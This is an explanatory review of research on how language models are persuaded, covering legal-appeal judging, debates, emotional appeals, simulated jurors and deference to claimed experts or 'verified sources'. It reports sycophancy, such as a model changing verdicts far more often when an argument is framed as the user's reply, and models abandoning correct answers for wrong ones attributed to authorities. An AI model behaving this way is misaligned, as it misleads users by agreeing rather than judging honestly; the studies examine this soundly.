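Law is a useful setting for testing models because judges are supposed to respond to arguments without simply siding with the better advocate. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, chose 15 appeal cases on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides of every case. Twenty model set-ups then acted as judges. In each trial, the judge read the facts and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and named the winner. The advocates had a 300-word limit, so length should matter much less than it did on ChangeMyView.

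The advocates were assigned to sides at random. A judge that ignored the quality of the advocacy would therefore give each advocate about half of the wins, and Suttle and Lillis define persuadability as the distance from half:

persuadability = |wins for advocate A − wins for advocate B| ÷ (2 × number of trials)

If A wins 75 trials out of 100 and B wins 25, persuadability is (75 − 25) ÷ 200 = 0.25. A score of 0 means the advocate's identity made no difference, and 0.5 means the same advocate always won.

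When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of trials, depending on the judge. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, meaning the stronger advocate typically won 58% to 70% of the time. The lowest scores are less impressive than they look, because a judge that decided at random would still score about 0.04. Each pair met only about 100 times per judge in each version of the experiment, and random decisions over that many trials would rarely split exactly in half.

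#### Two reasons for a low score

A judge can score low because its verdict is hard to change, or because it doesn't distinguish strong arguments from weak ones. Suttle and Lillis ran two further tests to find out which. In one, they swapped the order of the two sides. In the other, the judge first decided the case without any arguments and was then given a single argument for the side it had ruled against.

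| Judge | Stronger advocate's win rate, most unequal pair | Verdict changed when the order changed | Verdict changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, larger thinking budget | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |

(The last two columns for Gemini come from version 3.1, because Google had withdrawn the earlier one.)

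GPT-5-nano and Gemini have similar scores in the first column, apparently for opposite reasons. GPT-5-nano changed its verdict in 58% of the reordered trials, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. It also changed its verdict in response to most one-sided arguments. Gemini rarely changed its verdict in either test. The main score alone would not show that low persuadability is a good sign for Gemini and a bad one for GPT-5-nano.

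The one-sided test also produced the clearest example of a model responding to something other than reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger thinking budget, changed its verdict in 11% of trials when it saw the facts and the opposing argument. It changed its verdict in 55% when the prompt also included its earlier answer and presented the same argument as the user's reply. Suttle and Lillis attribute the increase to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. GPT-5.1, however, changed its verdict slightly less often when it saw its earlier answer.

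#### Better points or better presentation?

Stronger advocates might win because they find better legal points or because they present the same points better. To separate these explanations, Suttle and Lillis ran every case in two versions. In one, the advocates had only the facts and the legal question. In the other, they also had a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. If finding the right points were all that mattered, the summary should have narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker advocates.

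Persuadability fell slightly in most set-ups, but never by a statistically significant amount. The researchers then had two copies of the same model argue against each other before four judges, and gave only one copy the summary. The copy with the summary won 61% of these contests on average for GPT-4o and 54% for GPT-5.1. For comparison, the stronger advocate in the most unequal pair won about 80% of the time before the same judges, whether or not the advocates had the summary.

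Knowing the right points therefore seems to help, and to help the weaker advocate more, but it explains only a modest part of the gap. The rest may reflect reasoning as well as style, since an advocate that applies a rule carefully to the facts reasons better than one that only mentions it, even if both had the same summary. The experiment separates having the points from making them well, which involves both logic and rhetoric.

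The researchers' other test of content is harder to interpret. Judges were less persuadable on Irish cases than on American ones in 34 of 40 comparisons. Suttle and Lillis see this as a sign that legal content matters, because models probably know less Irish law and so have less to draw on. But they also suggest that a judge who knows the law well should be harder to sway, which would make judges less persuadable on the American cases. With only five cases per country, the Irish ones may also have been more one-sided.

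#### Which features predicted success

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 count the separate arguments in each text and classify the first, last and main ones. An argument could rest on the wording of the law, its purpose, its fit with the rest of the legal system, or precedent (earlier court decisions).

| Feature | Association with winning |
|---|---|
| More arguments than the opponent | Won 43% to 59% of trials, depending on the judge |
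| Several types of argument | Slightly more wins with most judges, but statistically significant for only 3 of 20 |
| Main argument about purpose instead of wording | Odds of winning about 35% lower |
| First argument about precedent instead of wording | Odds of winning about 26% higher |

Making more arguments did not reliably help an advocate win. The four Qwen set-ups favoured the advocate who made more arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one who made fewer. This is some evidence that model judges do not simply count reasons, but the argument counts are unreliable because two human annotators agreed on the number in only one of 50 texts.

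The results for types of argument are only correlations. Suttle and Lillis point out that an advocate may appeal to a law's purpose because its wording is unhelpful, and the weak position would then explain both the choice of argument and the defeat. Claude's label for the main argument also matched the reference label only half of the time. Still, GPT-5.1, the strongest advocate, made purpose its main argument in 36% of its texts, compared with 55% to 66% for the others. The choice of argument may well have contributed to the outcomes.

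#### What law graduates preferred

Two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of the same case, and chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs (kappa = 0.116). Both preferred GPT-5.1 overall, as the model judges did. The model judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last. It won 44% of its comparisons with one graduate and 49% with the other.

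Suttle and Lillis suggest that the models respond to something the graduates don't value. That is plausible, but each graduate saw GPT-4o in only 90 pairs, which leaves a margin of error of about 10 points. The graduates also compared two arguments for the same side, while the models decided between opposing sides. In a fairer test, experienced judges would decide the same trials as the models.

### Sounding persuasive and winning a debate

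*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* compares people and models on how persuasive they are and whether they win debates logically. Thirteen computer science students and nine model set-ups took part in 192 debates about government intervention in British healthcare, immigration and welfare. The set-ups used GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, each in one basic and two more elaborate forms. Crowd workers compared four-turn excerpts for persuasiveness, and software recorded the logical winner by tracking the claims each debater was committed to.

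The crowd ranked all nine models above every student on perceived persuasiveness. The student who ranked first on logic came only 15th with the crowd. The crowd's two favorite set-ups, elaborate versions of GPT-4o and Grok 3, fell to 13th and 14th on logic. The researchers conclude that models dominate on appearance but fall sharply on logic, while humans show the opposite pattern.

The published rankings support a milder conclusion:

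| | Average rank, perceived persuasiveness | Average rank, logic |
|---|---|---|
| 9 model set-ups | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| 13 students | 16.0 | 13.9 |

(These averages are calculated from the rankings, where 1 is best.) The models' advantage was smaller on logic, but they still did better than the students. All nine models were in the top 14, and students filled the bottom eight places. The two rankings put 38% of pairs of debaters in opposite orders, compared with about 50% expected if the rankings were unrelated.

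The logical ranking is also based on debate results, which are a narrower measure than its name suggests. A debater loses by conceding the opponent's original claim or withdrawing its own, and debates that run out of time or turns are draws. Each model judges whether it has conceded, so a stubborn debater with poor arguments could avoid losing, while a reasonable one that admits a good point could rank lower. The team acknowledges this problem and suggests using a neutral adjudicator. It didn't test whether the differences between the rankings could be due to chance.

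Differences in stubbornness might explain part of the gap. Developers train chatbots to be agreeable, which could make their writing pleasant to read and make them quick to concede. If so, the results would reflect agreeableness more than logic.

### Can models assess the parts of an argument?

To reward good reasoning, a model judge has to recognize it. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2025) collected 51 debates, 38 between a person and a model and 13 between two models. Five professional annotators extracted the arguments and recorded, among other things, whether the speaker gave reasons, whether the reasons were relevant and consistent, and whether the speaker had answered the other side's objections. They also scored each argument's strength and chose a winner for each debate. Four models then did the same task with the same instructions.

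The annotators' agreement with each other, measured by weighted kappa (which gives partial credit for near misses), averaged 0.86 on everything except the winner, where it was only 0.41. The models' agreement with the annotators ranged from 0.0 to 0.6, and the best average was only 0.3. GPT-4o did best, reaching 0.6 on whether reasons were consistent and relevant.

That is a large gap, but the annotators were professionals, and the researchers had used their feedback from a trial round to revise the instructions. The 0.86 is far above the figures for lightly trained people in other studies, so it shows what people can do with careful preparation rather than how well an ordinary reader would do.

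The models were also less consistent than the annotators. The annotators chose the side they had given more points as the winner in 73% of debates, compared with 55% for the models on average.

On average, the models chose the second speaker, a language model, in 62% of debates, while the annotators chose it in 37%. Much of this difference comes from draws, which the annotators declared in 24% of debates and the models in almost none. Without draws, the annotators chose the second speaker about 49% of the time, which cuts the gap from 25 points to about 13. Some of the remaining gap could be due to a preference for whoever speaks second.

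de Wynter and Yuan conclude that the models do not understand the debates. Low agreement on 51 debates seems too little to support such a broad claim, and all four models are now well out of date. A narrower conclusion is safer: a model's verdict on who won a debate is not good evidence that it has followed the argument.

### When evidence is also authority

Citing a study makes it especially hard to separate reasoning from its appearance. Suppose that the campaigner for a lower speed limit outside the school writes:

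"The national road safety institute found that injuries outside schools fell by a third after towns lowered the limit."

When a sentence cites a fall in injuries and names an institute, the fall is a logical appeal (logos) and the name is a credibility appeal (ethos). If the sentence persuades someone, either part could be responsible. Labelling it as both is accurate but doesn't show how much each part contributed.

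Legal precedent is also both a logical and a credibility appeal. An earlier ruling may contain good reasoning, but it also has the authority of the court that made it, and some courts must follow it. The higher win rate for texts that opened with precedent could therefore reflect the reasoning, the court's authority or the strength of the case.

The two parts can't be completely separated, even in principle. A respected institute is more likely to have counted the injuries correctly, so a sensible reader should give its finding more weight than an anonymous one. A response to the name looks like a mistake only if it is too large, or if the name adds weight to a finding that doesn't support the conclusion.

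An experiment can test for this by varying the source and the finding separately:

| | Finding that supports the lower limit | Finding that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Respected source | "The national road safety institute found that injuries outside schools fell by a third after towns lowered the limit." | "The national road safety institute found that most parents know the limit outside their school." |
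| Unnamed source | "A recently completed research study found that injuries outside schools fell by a third after towns lowered the limit." | "A recently completed research study found that most parents know the limit outside their school." |

Comparing the columns shows the effect of the evidence, and comparing the rows shows the effect of the name. If the institute's name helps the irrelevant finding as much as the relevant one, readers are probably deferring to the name without considering whether the finding is relevant. A judge that follows the reasoning should find the relevant finding much more persuasive than the irrelevant one, whichever source it sees.

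The comparison needs several other controls. The unnamed version should refer to a study in about as many words, because deleting the reference to the institute would also shorten the message and remove any sign that research exists. The figures and the rest of the wording should be identical. The institute and the study should be fictional, since a real study may be in a model's training data, and a person may have read about it in the news. Researchers should measure the views of both people and models beforehand, then show them the same messages.

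None of the experiments above does all of this. de Wynter and Yuan come closest to holding the words fixed, in a small side experiment that played recordings of the debates to three groups of five people and varied what they knew about the speakers. The group that didn't know AI was involved reported changing their minds in 62% of cases, compared with about 34% in the two groups that knew. Groups of five are too small to support a firm conclusion on their own, and the cue was an AI label instead of a credential. But all three groups heard the same arguments, so differences in reasoning can't explain the result.

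## Emotional appeals

Emotion is also hard to separate from argument, because a frightening message usually gives a reason to be frightened. Psychologists have nevertheless tested emotional appeals on people since the 1950s, often by warning them about dangers to their health or safety. Their results provide a rough human baseline for how strongly models respond to emotion.

### How much emotion moves people

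*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples from 127 articles, covering 27,372 people. Each study compared people who received a fear appeal with a comparison group and measured their attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The average effect was d = 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35), where d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. At this effect size, the average person who received the fear appeal ended up closer to the recommended position than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the appeal had no effect.

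Some kinds of message did better than others:

| Stronger kind of message | d | Weaker kind of message | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the reader can act, or that acting will help | 0.43 | Says neither | 0.21 |
| Recommends doing something once | 0.43 | Recommends doing something repeatedly | 0.21 |
| Stresses both how bad the danger is and the reader's own risk | 0.39 | Stresses neither | 0.12 |

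Psychologists use the term "efficacy statement" for an assurance that the reader can act or that acting will help. A frightening message about the road outside a school would probably be more persuasive if it ended by saying that one email to the council could get the speed limit lowered, and less persuasive if it asked parents to patrol the road every week.

These comparisons are mostly between different experiments, which may also differ in other ways. Experiments that varied efficacy directly had mixed results. In an experiment by Wong and Cappella, which the meta-analysis includes, fear had no effect without an efficacy statement (d = −0.01) and a large effect with one (d = 0.81). In a smaller experiment by Wurtele and Maddux, the effect of fear was 1.42 with no efficacy statement and 1.22 with both kinds of efficacy statement.

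In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, very frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones (d = −0.05). But the 95% interval runs from −0.34 to 0.24, so a modest benefit or harm from the added fear is still possible.

Tannenbaum and colleagues conclude from their meta-analysis that fear appeals work in almost all circumstances, and they identified none in which the appeals backfire. These conclusions are about average effects; effects in individual samples ranged from about −1.6 to 3.0, and chance explains only part of that spread. The University of Waterloo course page *Fear Appeals in Health Communication Campaigns* contrasts these findings with a 2013 meta-analysis of only six studies, which found that threats had a limited effect, and only when people felt able to act.

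Researchers also have much less evidence about what people do than about what they say. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one study checked whether people got vaccinated, and the fear appeal made no difference.

#### Stories and statistics

Other meta-analyses compare stories with statistics. This comparison only roughly matches the one between emotional and logical appeals, because a story can be evidence and a statistic can be upsetting.

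Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, analysed 61 papers and found that whether stories or statistics persuade better depends on how emotionally engaged people are. Stories did better when the threat was severe, the issue concerned health, or the issue affected the reader personally. Statistics did better under the opposite conditions.

A later meta-analysis, Xu's *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Effectiveness of Narrative vs. Statistical Evidence* (2023), found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between stories and statistics. It combined 65 direct comparisons with 13,113 participants, and the average correlation between type of evidence and persuasion was 0.016. Health messages also showed no reliable overall difference, although stories were more persuasive in those that promoted prevention.

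The experiments may disagree partly because they measured different things. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015) reports that statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, while stories had more influence on intentions. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (2025) also found that stories strengthened people's intentions, as well as their sense of risk. A parent who reads about an injured child might therefore decide to write to the council without changing how dangerous they think the road is.

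The finding about personal relevance doesn't fit easily with the elaboration likelihood model, which predicts that people with a stake in an issue weigh the arguments more carefully. Having a stake may make people both more thoughtful and more emotional, or it may lead them to treat a vivid case as a good argument. Either way, people who read carefully may still respond emotionally.

### Rewriting an argument to change its emotion

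Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, tried to change the emotion in an argument while keeping the argument itself the same. (This is a separate project from the ChangeMyView study by Chen and colleagues.) The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers collected 250 pairs of arguments. Both arguments in a pair took the same side on the same topic, but they expected one to stir more emotion than the other.
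2. GPT-4o rewrote the emotional argument in neutral language and the neutral argument in emotional language.
3. Five people compared the two originals, then the pairs in which one or both arguments had been rewritten. For each pair, they said which argument was more convincing, or that the two were equal. They also said which stirred stronger emotions.
4. The researchers checked whether each person's verdict on a rewritten pair differed from their verdict on the originals.

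Emotion counts as having a positive effect if an argument becomes less convincing when GPT-4o removes its emotion, and a negative effect if the argument becomes more convincing. For example, the effect is positive if a reader finds a plea about a child on the kerb more convincing than a paragraph about stopping distances, but finds the two equally convincing after the emotion is removed from the plea.

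Nobody compared an argument directly with its rewritten version, because the researchers worried that readers would then answer according to whether they thought emotion *should* matter. The second argument gives readers a fixed point of comparison and makes the study's purpose less obvious.

#### What people did

People's verdicts stayed the same in 54% to 62% of cases, depending on the set of arguments. When verdicts changed, the direction of the change depended on the material. The table covers four of the five sets. The negative figures for the two sets on war and migration are calculated from the other published rates.

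| Arguments | More emotion made the argument more convincing | More emotion made it less convincing |
|---|---|---|
| English parliamentary debates on war and migration | 25% | about 19% |
| German parliamentary debates on war and migration | 20% | about 20% |
| English online debates | about 18% | about 18% |
| German arguments about factual and other statements | 14% | 30% |

The fifth set came from British debates on bills about families and animals. Across the three parliamentary sets, positive effects exceeded negative ones by an average of eight points, and the family and animal bills must account for most of that gap. The difference between English and German is small, and it may have little to do with language, because the English and German readers judged different speeches.

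Chen and Eger conclude that emotion strengthens an argument more often than it weakens it. Positive effects do lead on average, but by only (3 × 8 + 0 − 16) ÷ 5 = 1.6 points if all five sets count equally. A better summary is that emotion helped in some political debates and hurt when people wanted facts.

Emotion may have caused fewer changes than the 54% to 62% figure suggests, because some people would presumably have changed their answers if they had judged the same pair twice. The researchers don't report how many. But the figure could also miss shifts in opinion that were too small to change a three-way choice. The gap between positive and negative effects is more informative, because random changes should be about equally common in both directions.

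#### Did only the emotion change?

The rewriting worked reasonably well. Readers found the emotional versions more emotional in all five sets, and crowd workers rated 50 rewrites an average of 4.5 out of 5 for keeping the content.

The two examples printed in full are less reassuring. One, a speech about Ukrainian refugees, lost support when GPT-4o removed the emotion. The neutral version is about half as long (70 words instead of 136), and it replaces "millions in donations" with unspecified financial contributions. Since longer replies did better on ChangeMyView, the missing words could explain the lost support.

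In the other example, an argument that sharks can get cancer became less convincing when GPT-4o made it emotional. The original mentions that scientists have already found cancer in sharks. The emotional version replaces this with a lament for the fate of the kings of the oceans. Readers may have preferred the original because it included the evidence, rather than because they disliked the emotion.

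#### What the models did

Chen and Eger gave the same comparisons to 11 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. In aggregate, the models responded much as people did. Their verdicts stayed the same in about 48% to 68% of cases, and emotion helped more often than it hurt for every model except Qwen2.5-7B. The model and human figures aren't entirely comparable, because each model's verdict was a majority vote over five runs, which removes some random changes, while the human figures are averages over individuals.

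The models did much worse on single items. The researchers tested how well each model matched the majority human verdict on whether emotion had helped, hurt or made no difference. The best F1 scores were 0.415 in English (Llama-3.3-70B) and 0.447 in German (GPT-4o), while random guessing would score about 0.33. These scores make the models look better than they are, because each comes from whichever of three prompts worked best for that model.

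A model can therefore respond to emotional appeals about as often as people do, but to different arguments. Part of this mismatch arises because people also disagree with each other. All five readers agreed on which argument was more convincing in only 4.5% to 16% of pairs, depending on the set. The researchers don't report how well one more reader would have predicted the majority, so we can't tell how much of the mismatch is specific to models.

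### Emotional statements before simulated jurors

Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, tested models on criminal trials, where emotional speeches are common. The benchmark, JuryBench, has 500 invented American cases that GPT-5.4 wrote and a practising lawyer checked. Each case has two versions of the defendant, one who fits a stereotype and one who doesn't. Twenty models played 12 jurors with different backgrounds and political views, and chose a verdict with and without a statement from the defendant.

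An expert scored every possible verdict for severity, from 0 (not guilty) to 15. The effect of a statement is:

statement effect = severity without the statement − severity with it

A positive result means the statement helped the defendant. If a juror moves from a charge worth 8 to one worth 6, the effect is 2.

Most verdicts stayed the same, with shares ranging from 68% for Kimi K2.5 to 86% for GPT-4o Mini. On average, statements helped defendants with five of the models and hurt them with the other 15. The average effects ranged from 0.55 for Gemini 3 Flash to −0.59 for Qwen3, both small on a 15-point scale.

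#### Were real jurors compared?

Wu asked 12 Americans without legal training, rather than real jurors, to judge 25 of the cases, first without the statement and then with it. The table compares them with three models on the same cases.

| Judge | Average statement effect | Milder verdict | Harsher verdict | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 lay people | −0.29 | 13.3% | 16.5% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.50 | 16.2% | 5.5% | 78.3% |
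| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.29 | 14.2% | 15.5% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3 | −0.92 | 11.0% | 21.7% | 67.3% |

The statements helped defendants more with eight of the models than with people, and less with the other 12. The effect on DeepSeek V4 Pro was nearly identical to the effect on people. But the human sample is small, and the difference between 13.3% and 16.5% could easily be due to chance. The participants also read short texts alone, without watching a defendant speak or discussing the case with other jurors. Wu presents the comparison as a check on whether models and people reason similarly, not as a representative test of human juries.

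#### When a statement backfires

The jurors' explanations suggest several ways in which a statement can do harm:

- **Remorse can sound like an admission.** Some simulated jurors treated an apology as a sign that the defendant was responsible. The lay participants gave this reason most often when they chose a harsher verdict.
- **A moving speech can seem like a performance.** In a bribery case, a Claude Haiku 4.5 juror decided that the defendant's charisma could not outweigh the financial evidence, and convicted him. Without the statement, the same juror had acquitted him.
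- **The statement can conflict with the evidence.** Some Claude Sonnet 4.6 jurors convicted because they thought inconsistencies had damaged the defendant's credibility.

These explanations are only suggestive, since a model's stated reason may not be what caused its verdict.

Wu had the expert rate each statement for emotion and remorse, then fitted a regression to separate the two. Lay participants gave milder verdicts when emotion was stronger (coefficient 0.173) and harsher ones when remorse was stronger (−0.168). Both results were statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests because the same few people judged the same few cases.

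The models varied more. A modest majority gave milder verdicts when emotion was stronger, while remorse had no clear effect on about half. The most consistent factor was whether the defendant's background suited the juror's politics.

Wu also fitted a more complicated regression and concluded that emotion and remorse can each backfire alone but help when a statement combines them. This is plausible, but some of the coefficients are very large and nearly cancel each other out. For GPT-4o Mini, the coefficient is 8.3 for background fit and −7.9 for its combination with emotion. This usually means that the factors overlap too much for a regression to separate them.

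A more basic limit on what JuryBench can show about emotion is that its statements contain legal defences as well as feelings. One Gemini 3 Flash juror switched to "not guilty" after the defendant explained that she had wanted to protect her family from retaliation. Her explanation is moving, but it is also a reason to acquit her, so the juror may not have been responding to emotion.

### Adding emotion and relying on it

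Models in these two experiments responded to emotion about as often as people did. But on ChangeMyView, models accepted 24.34% of the purely emotional replies, while people accepted 41.67%. These findings are compatible because the experiments measured different things.

Chen and Eger rewrote arguments to change how much emotion they contained, while the purely emotional replies on ChangeMyView had no logical argument that GPT-5.1 could identify. A judge who ignored emotion completely would therefore respond differently in the two experiments. If someone added a plea about a child to a paragraph about stopping distances, the judge's verdict would stay the same, as most people's verdicts did in the rewriting experiment. If the plea stood alone, the judge would find nothing to respond to and reject it, which would be unusual in the ChangeMyView experiment.

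Real models aren't completely insensitive to rewriting, since it changed many of their verdicts. But the example shows why a high rate of unchanged verdicts doesn't rule out a weakness with purely emotional messages.

The studies also asked different questions. People in the rewriting experiment compared two arguments for the same side, while posters on ChangeMyView reported whether their own view had changed. A story could change a poster's view without seeming like the stronger argument to an onlooker. JuryBench measures changed verdicts, but these concern someone else's guilt, and every juror also has the case evidence to consider.

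### Why models might respond less to emotion

If models really do undervalue purely emotional messages, there are at least three possible reasons. None has strong evidence behind it.

**Training might favour neutral analysis.** Developers may reward chatbots for balanced, reasoned answers, which could also make the chatbots more responsive to reasoned arguments from others. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind What You Ask For*, offer indirect support. They asked 12 models to write persuasive arguments on topics such as the death penalty and counted different kinds of words. The models generally used the fewest emotional words when the instructions didn't ask for a rational or emotional style. But they also used the fewest words associated with reasoning, and most models used more angry words than they did when given a style, which doesn't look much like neutral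 analysis. The experiment also tested models only as writers, and a model that writes drily might still be persuaded by emotional writing. A better test would compare how the same model responds to purely emotional replies before and after its chatbot training.

**Models have no personal stake.** A model has no child at the school. Freling and colleagues found that stories work better on people when an issue affects them, which makes this explanation reasonable, but their evidence is about people. JuryBench provides a little evidence about models. One GPT-5 Mini juror, playing a mother, said she felt deep compassion for a defendant who feared for her baby. The wider effect of background fit also suggests that an invented identity can change how a model responds, but background fit measured political sympathy, which isn't the same as having something to lose. Researchers could test this explanation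 by telling a simulated poster that it has a child at the school and checking whether it accepts more emotional replies but no more logical ones.

**The wording of the task might favour logic.** On ChangeMyView, the models had to justify their verdicts, and it may be easier to justify accepting a statistic than accepting a plea. Chen and Eger tested a similar possibility with three prompts. The first asked only for a verdict. The second asked for an explanation and gave an example that praised statistics and criticized logical fallacies. The third gave an example that mentioned agreement and empathy. Most models responded to emotion at similar rates with all three. But with the second prompt, emotion hurt more often than it helped for GPT-3.5-turbo and the smallest Qwen model.

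The rewriting experiment is the most direct evidence for any of the three explanations, and it suggests that wording matters for some weak models but not for most. It doesn't settle the question for ChangeMyView, because every text in the experiment contained an argument that a model could cite in its explanation, and wording might matter more when a text appeals only to emotion.

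## How a claimed expert moves a language model

Credibility is easier to isolate than emotion. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) tested it with messages that contained no argument, only an answer and a label identifying its source. Models followed answers attributed to experts far more often than those attributed to friends or other models, even when the answers were wrong. It is harder to say whether this deference to experts is a mistake.

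### Experts, friends and other models

Bajaj and Tiganj tested Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 on three sets of 300 yes-or-no questions. BoolQ tests reading comprehension and supplies a passage with each question, StrategyQA requires several steps of reasoning, and ETHICS asks for moral judgments. Each model first answered alone. The researchers then added a line such as "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO." They varied the source (experts, friends or other models) and the number of answers (1, 3, 5 or 9). The quoted answers were always unanimous and were correct at random half the time, so they gave no information about the right answer.

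| Questions | Wrong when answering alone (range over the four models) | Followed nine wrong models | Followed nine wrong experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 10–12% | 16.0% | 36.5% |
| StrategyQA | 4–11% | 15.5% | 39.0% |
| ETHICS | 13–38% | 38.7% | 63.9% |

The second column matters because a model that would have been wrong anyway also counts as having followed the wrong sources. On BoolQ, nine wrong models raised the error rate by about 5 points, while nine wrong experts raised it by about 25. Friends had about the same effect as other models on all three datasets.

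In a regression, labeling the source as an expert rather than another model raised the log-odds of giving the stated answer by 1.00, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Going from one source to nine had a smaller effect, raising the log-odds by about 0.34 (0.155 × ln 9, if the regression used natural logarithms).

In a second experiment, one human and one model gave opposite answers. When the human was an expert, the tested models changed their original answer in only 7% of trials on BoolQ (about 171 of 2,400) and StrategyQA, and 13% on ETHICS. Of these changes, 91% on BoolQ, 95% on StrategyQA and 81% on ETHICS were towards the expert's answer. When the human was a friend, only 28% to 40% of changes were towards the friend's answer, and most were towards the other model's.

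### Is the deference a mistake?

The experiment can't answer this directly. Because the sources were right only half the time, deferring to them could only look bad, but the models had no way of knowing that. A fairer standard is Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which testimony should change a judge's confidence in a claim:

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(chance of the testimony if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)

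Suppose a source answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability r, whichever answer is right. One answer from that source should then shift the log-odds by ln(r ÷ (1 − r)). If n such sources agree and their errors are independent, the shifts add up:

total shift = n × ln(r ÷ (1 − r))

The rule can also be used to calculate the reliability that would justify an observed shift. Bajaj and Tiganj measured Llama's shifts on BoolQ from the probabilities it assigned to "YES" and "NO". When nine experts gave the wrong answer, the log-odds moved towards that answer by 7.97 on average. Dividing by nine gives 0.886 per expert, which corresponds to a reliability of 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.886), or 71%. The table repeats the calculation for the other sources and for weaker assumptions about independence.

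| Nine unanimous sources | Shift in log-odds | Reliability per source if all nine are independent | If they are worth three independent sources | If they are worth one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.97 | 71% | 93% | 99.97% |
| Other models | 3.70 | 60% | 77% | 98% |
| Friends | 2.31 | 56% | 68% | 91% |

The 71% figure looks moderate, even low for an expert. But independent agreement is strong evidence, so a shift of nearly 8 is less extreme than it seems. Nine independent experts who are each right 71% of the time will rarely all agree, and when they do, they are almost certainly right. The four models alone got only 88% to 90% of the BoolQ questions right, so they would be right more often if they adopted such a panel's unanimous answers.

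#### Why independence matters

Real experts often learn from the same textbooks and make the same mistakes. If all nine experts repeat one textbook, they count as one source, and Llama's shift is reasonable only if that source is right 99.97% of the time. Other models may also share mistakes, since models agreed with each other more than with people in the ChangeMyView study. A judge should therefore give nine agreeing models less weight than nine independent sources.

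The user might also have invented the panel. Suppose there is a 1% chance of this, and that an invented panel is equally likely to support either answer. Even if real experts never make mistakes, the user's claim should multiply the odds of the panel's answer by at most 199 (0.995 ÷ 0.005), a shift of 5.3. To justify a shift of 7.97, the chance of an invented panel would have to be below about 1 in 1,400, which seems far too low when anyone can type such a claim.

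#### What the model already knows

A shift of 7.97 multiplies the odds by about 2,900. If a model starts out 95% sure of the right answer, nine wrong experts should leave it more than 99% sure of the wrong one. If it starts out 99.99% sure, it should still favour the right answer, with about 78% confidence. So a model can reasonably defer to nine independent experts on a question it finds hard, but not on one it can answer with near certainty.

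On BoolQ, the model is also given the passage. If the experts read the same passage, their answers partly repeat evidence the model already has, so it should count only any new evidence they add.

#### Does Llama add up the experts?

The second experiment provides a check on the 71% figure. If Llama treated sources as independent, one expert opposed by one model should shift it towards the expert by (7.97 − 3.70) ÷ 9, or about 0.47. When the expert was wrong, the measured shift was 2.98.

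Some of that shift may come from a general loss of confidence rather than trust in the expert. When a friend and a model disagreed, Llama's log-odds moved only 0.09 towards the friend if the friend was wrong, but 2.48 away from the friend if the friend was right. This suggests that Llama favoured the model over the friend by about 1.2, and that its confidence in the right answer dropped by about 1.3 whenever sources disagreed. Subtracting 1.3 from 2.98 leaves about 1.7 for the expert, which is still more than three times the prediction.

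Llama therefore seems to give the first expert much more weight than the later ones. This is sensible when sources might share errors, but it means the 71% figure understates the weight given to a single expert. A shift of 1.7 implies a reliability of about 85%, or more if the opposing model also had some influence.

These calculations treat Llama's token probabilities as degrees of belief, so if those probabilities are generally too extreme, the shifts are too large. The comparison between sources is more reliable. Experts moved Llama about twice as much as other models did and more than three times as much as friends did. Giving experts more weight is reasonable, but the size of the shift looks excessive unless the sources are independent and the report is almost certainly genuine.

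### How authoritative the source sounds

Newer models also defer to sources, though to very different degrees. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and kept the questions that each model answered correctly. They then added a note that read "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]", where X was wrong.

| Model | Wrong answers without a source | Correct answers that switched |
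|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 44.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 10.0% | 62.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.2% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22.9% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 25.1% | 44.9% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 53.2% | 82.9% |

Under the Bayesian rule, a model with more knowledge should switch answers less often. Gemini's results fit this, although the software could parse only about 77% of its answers. But GPT-5.4 and Grok made about the same number of errors when answering alone, and Grok switched twice as often. Qwen3.5 made three times as many errors as GPT-5.4 but switched equally often. Differences in knowledge alone can't explain this pattern, so the models must also differ in how much weight they give a source.

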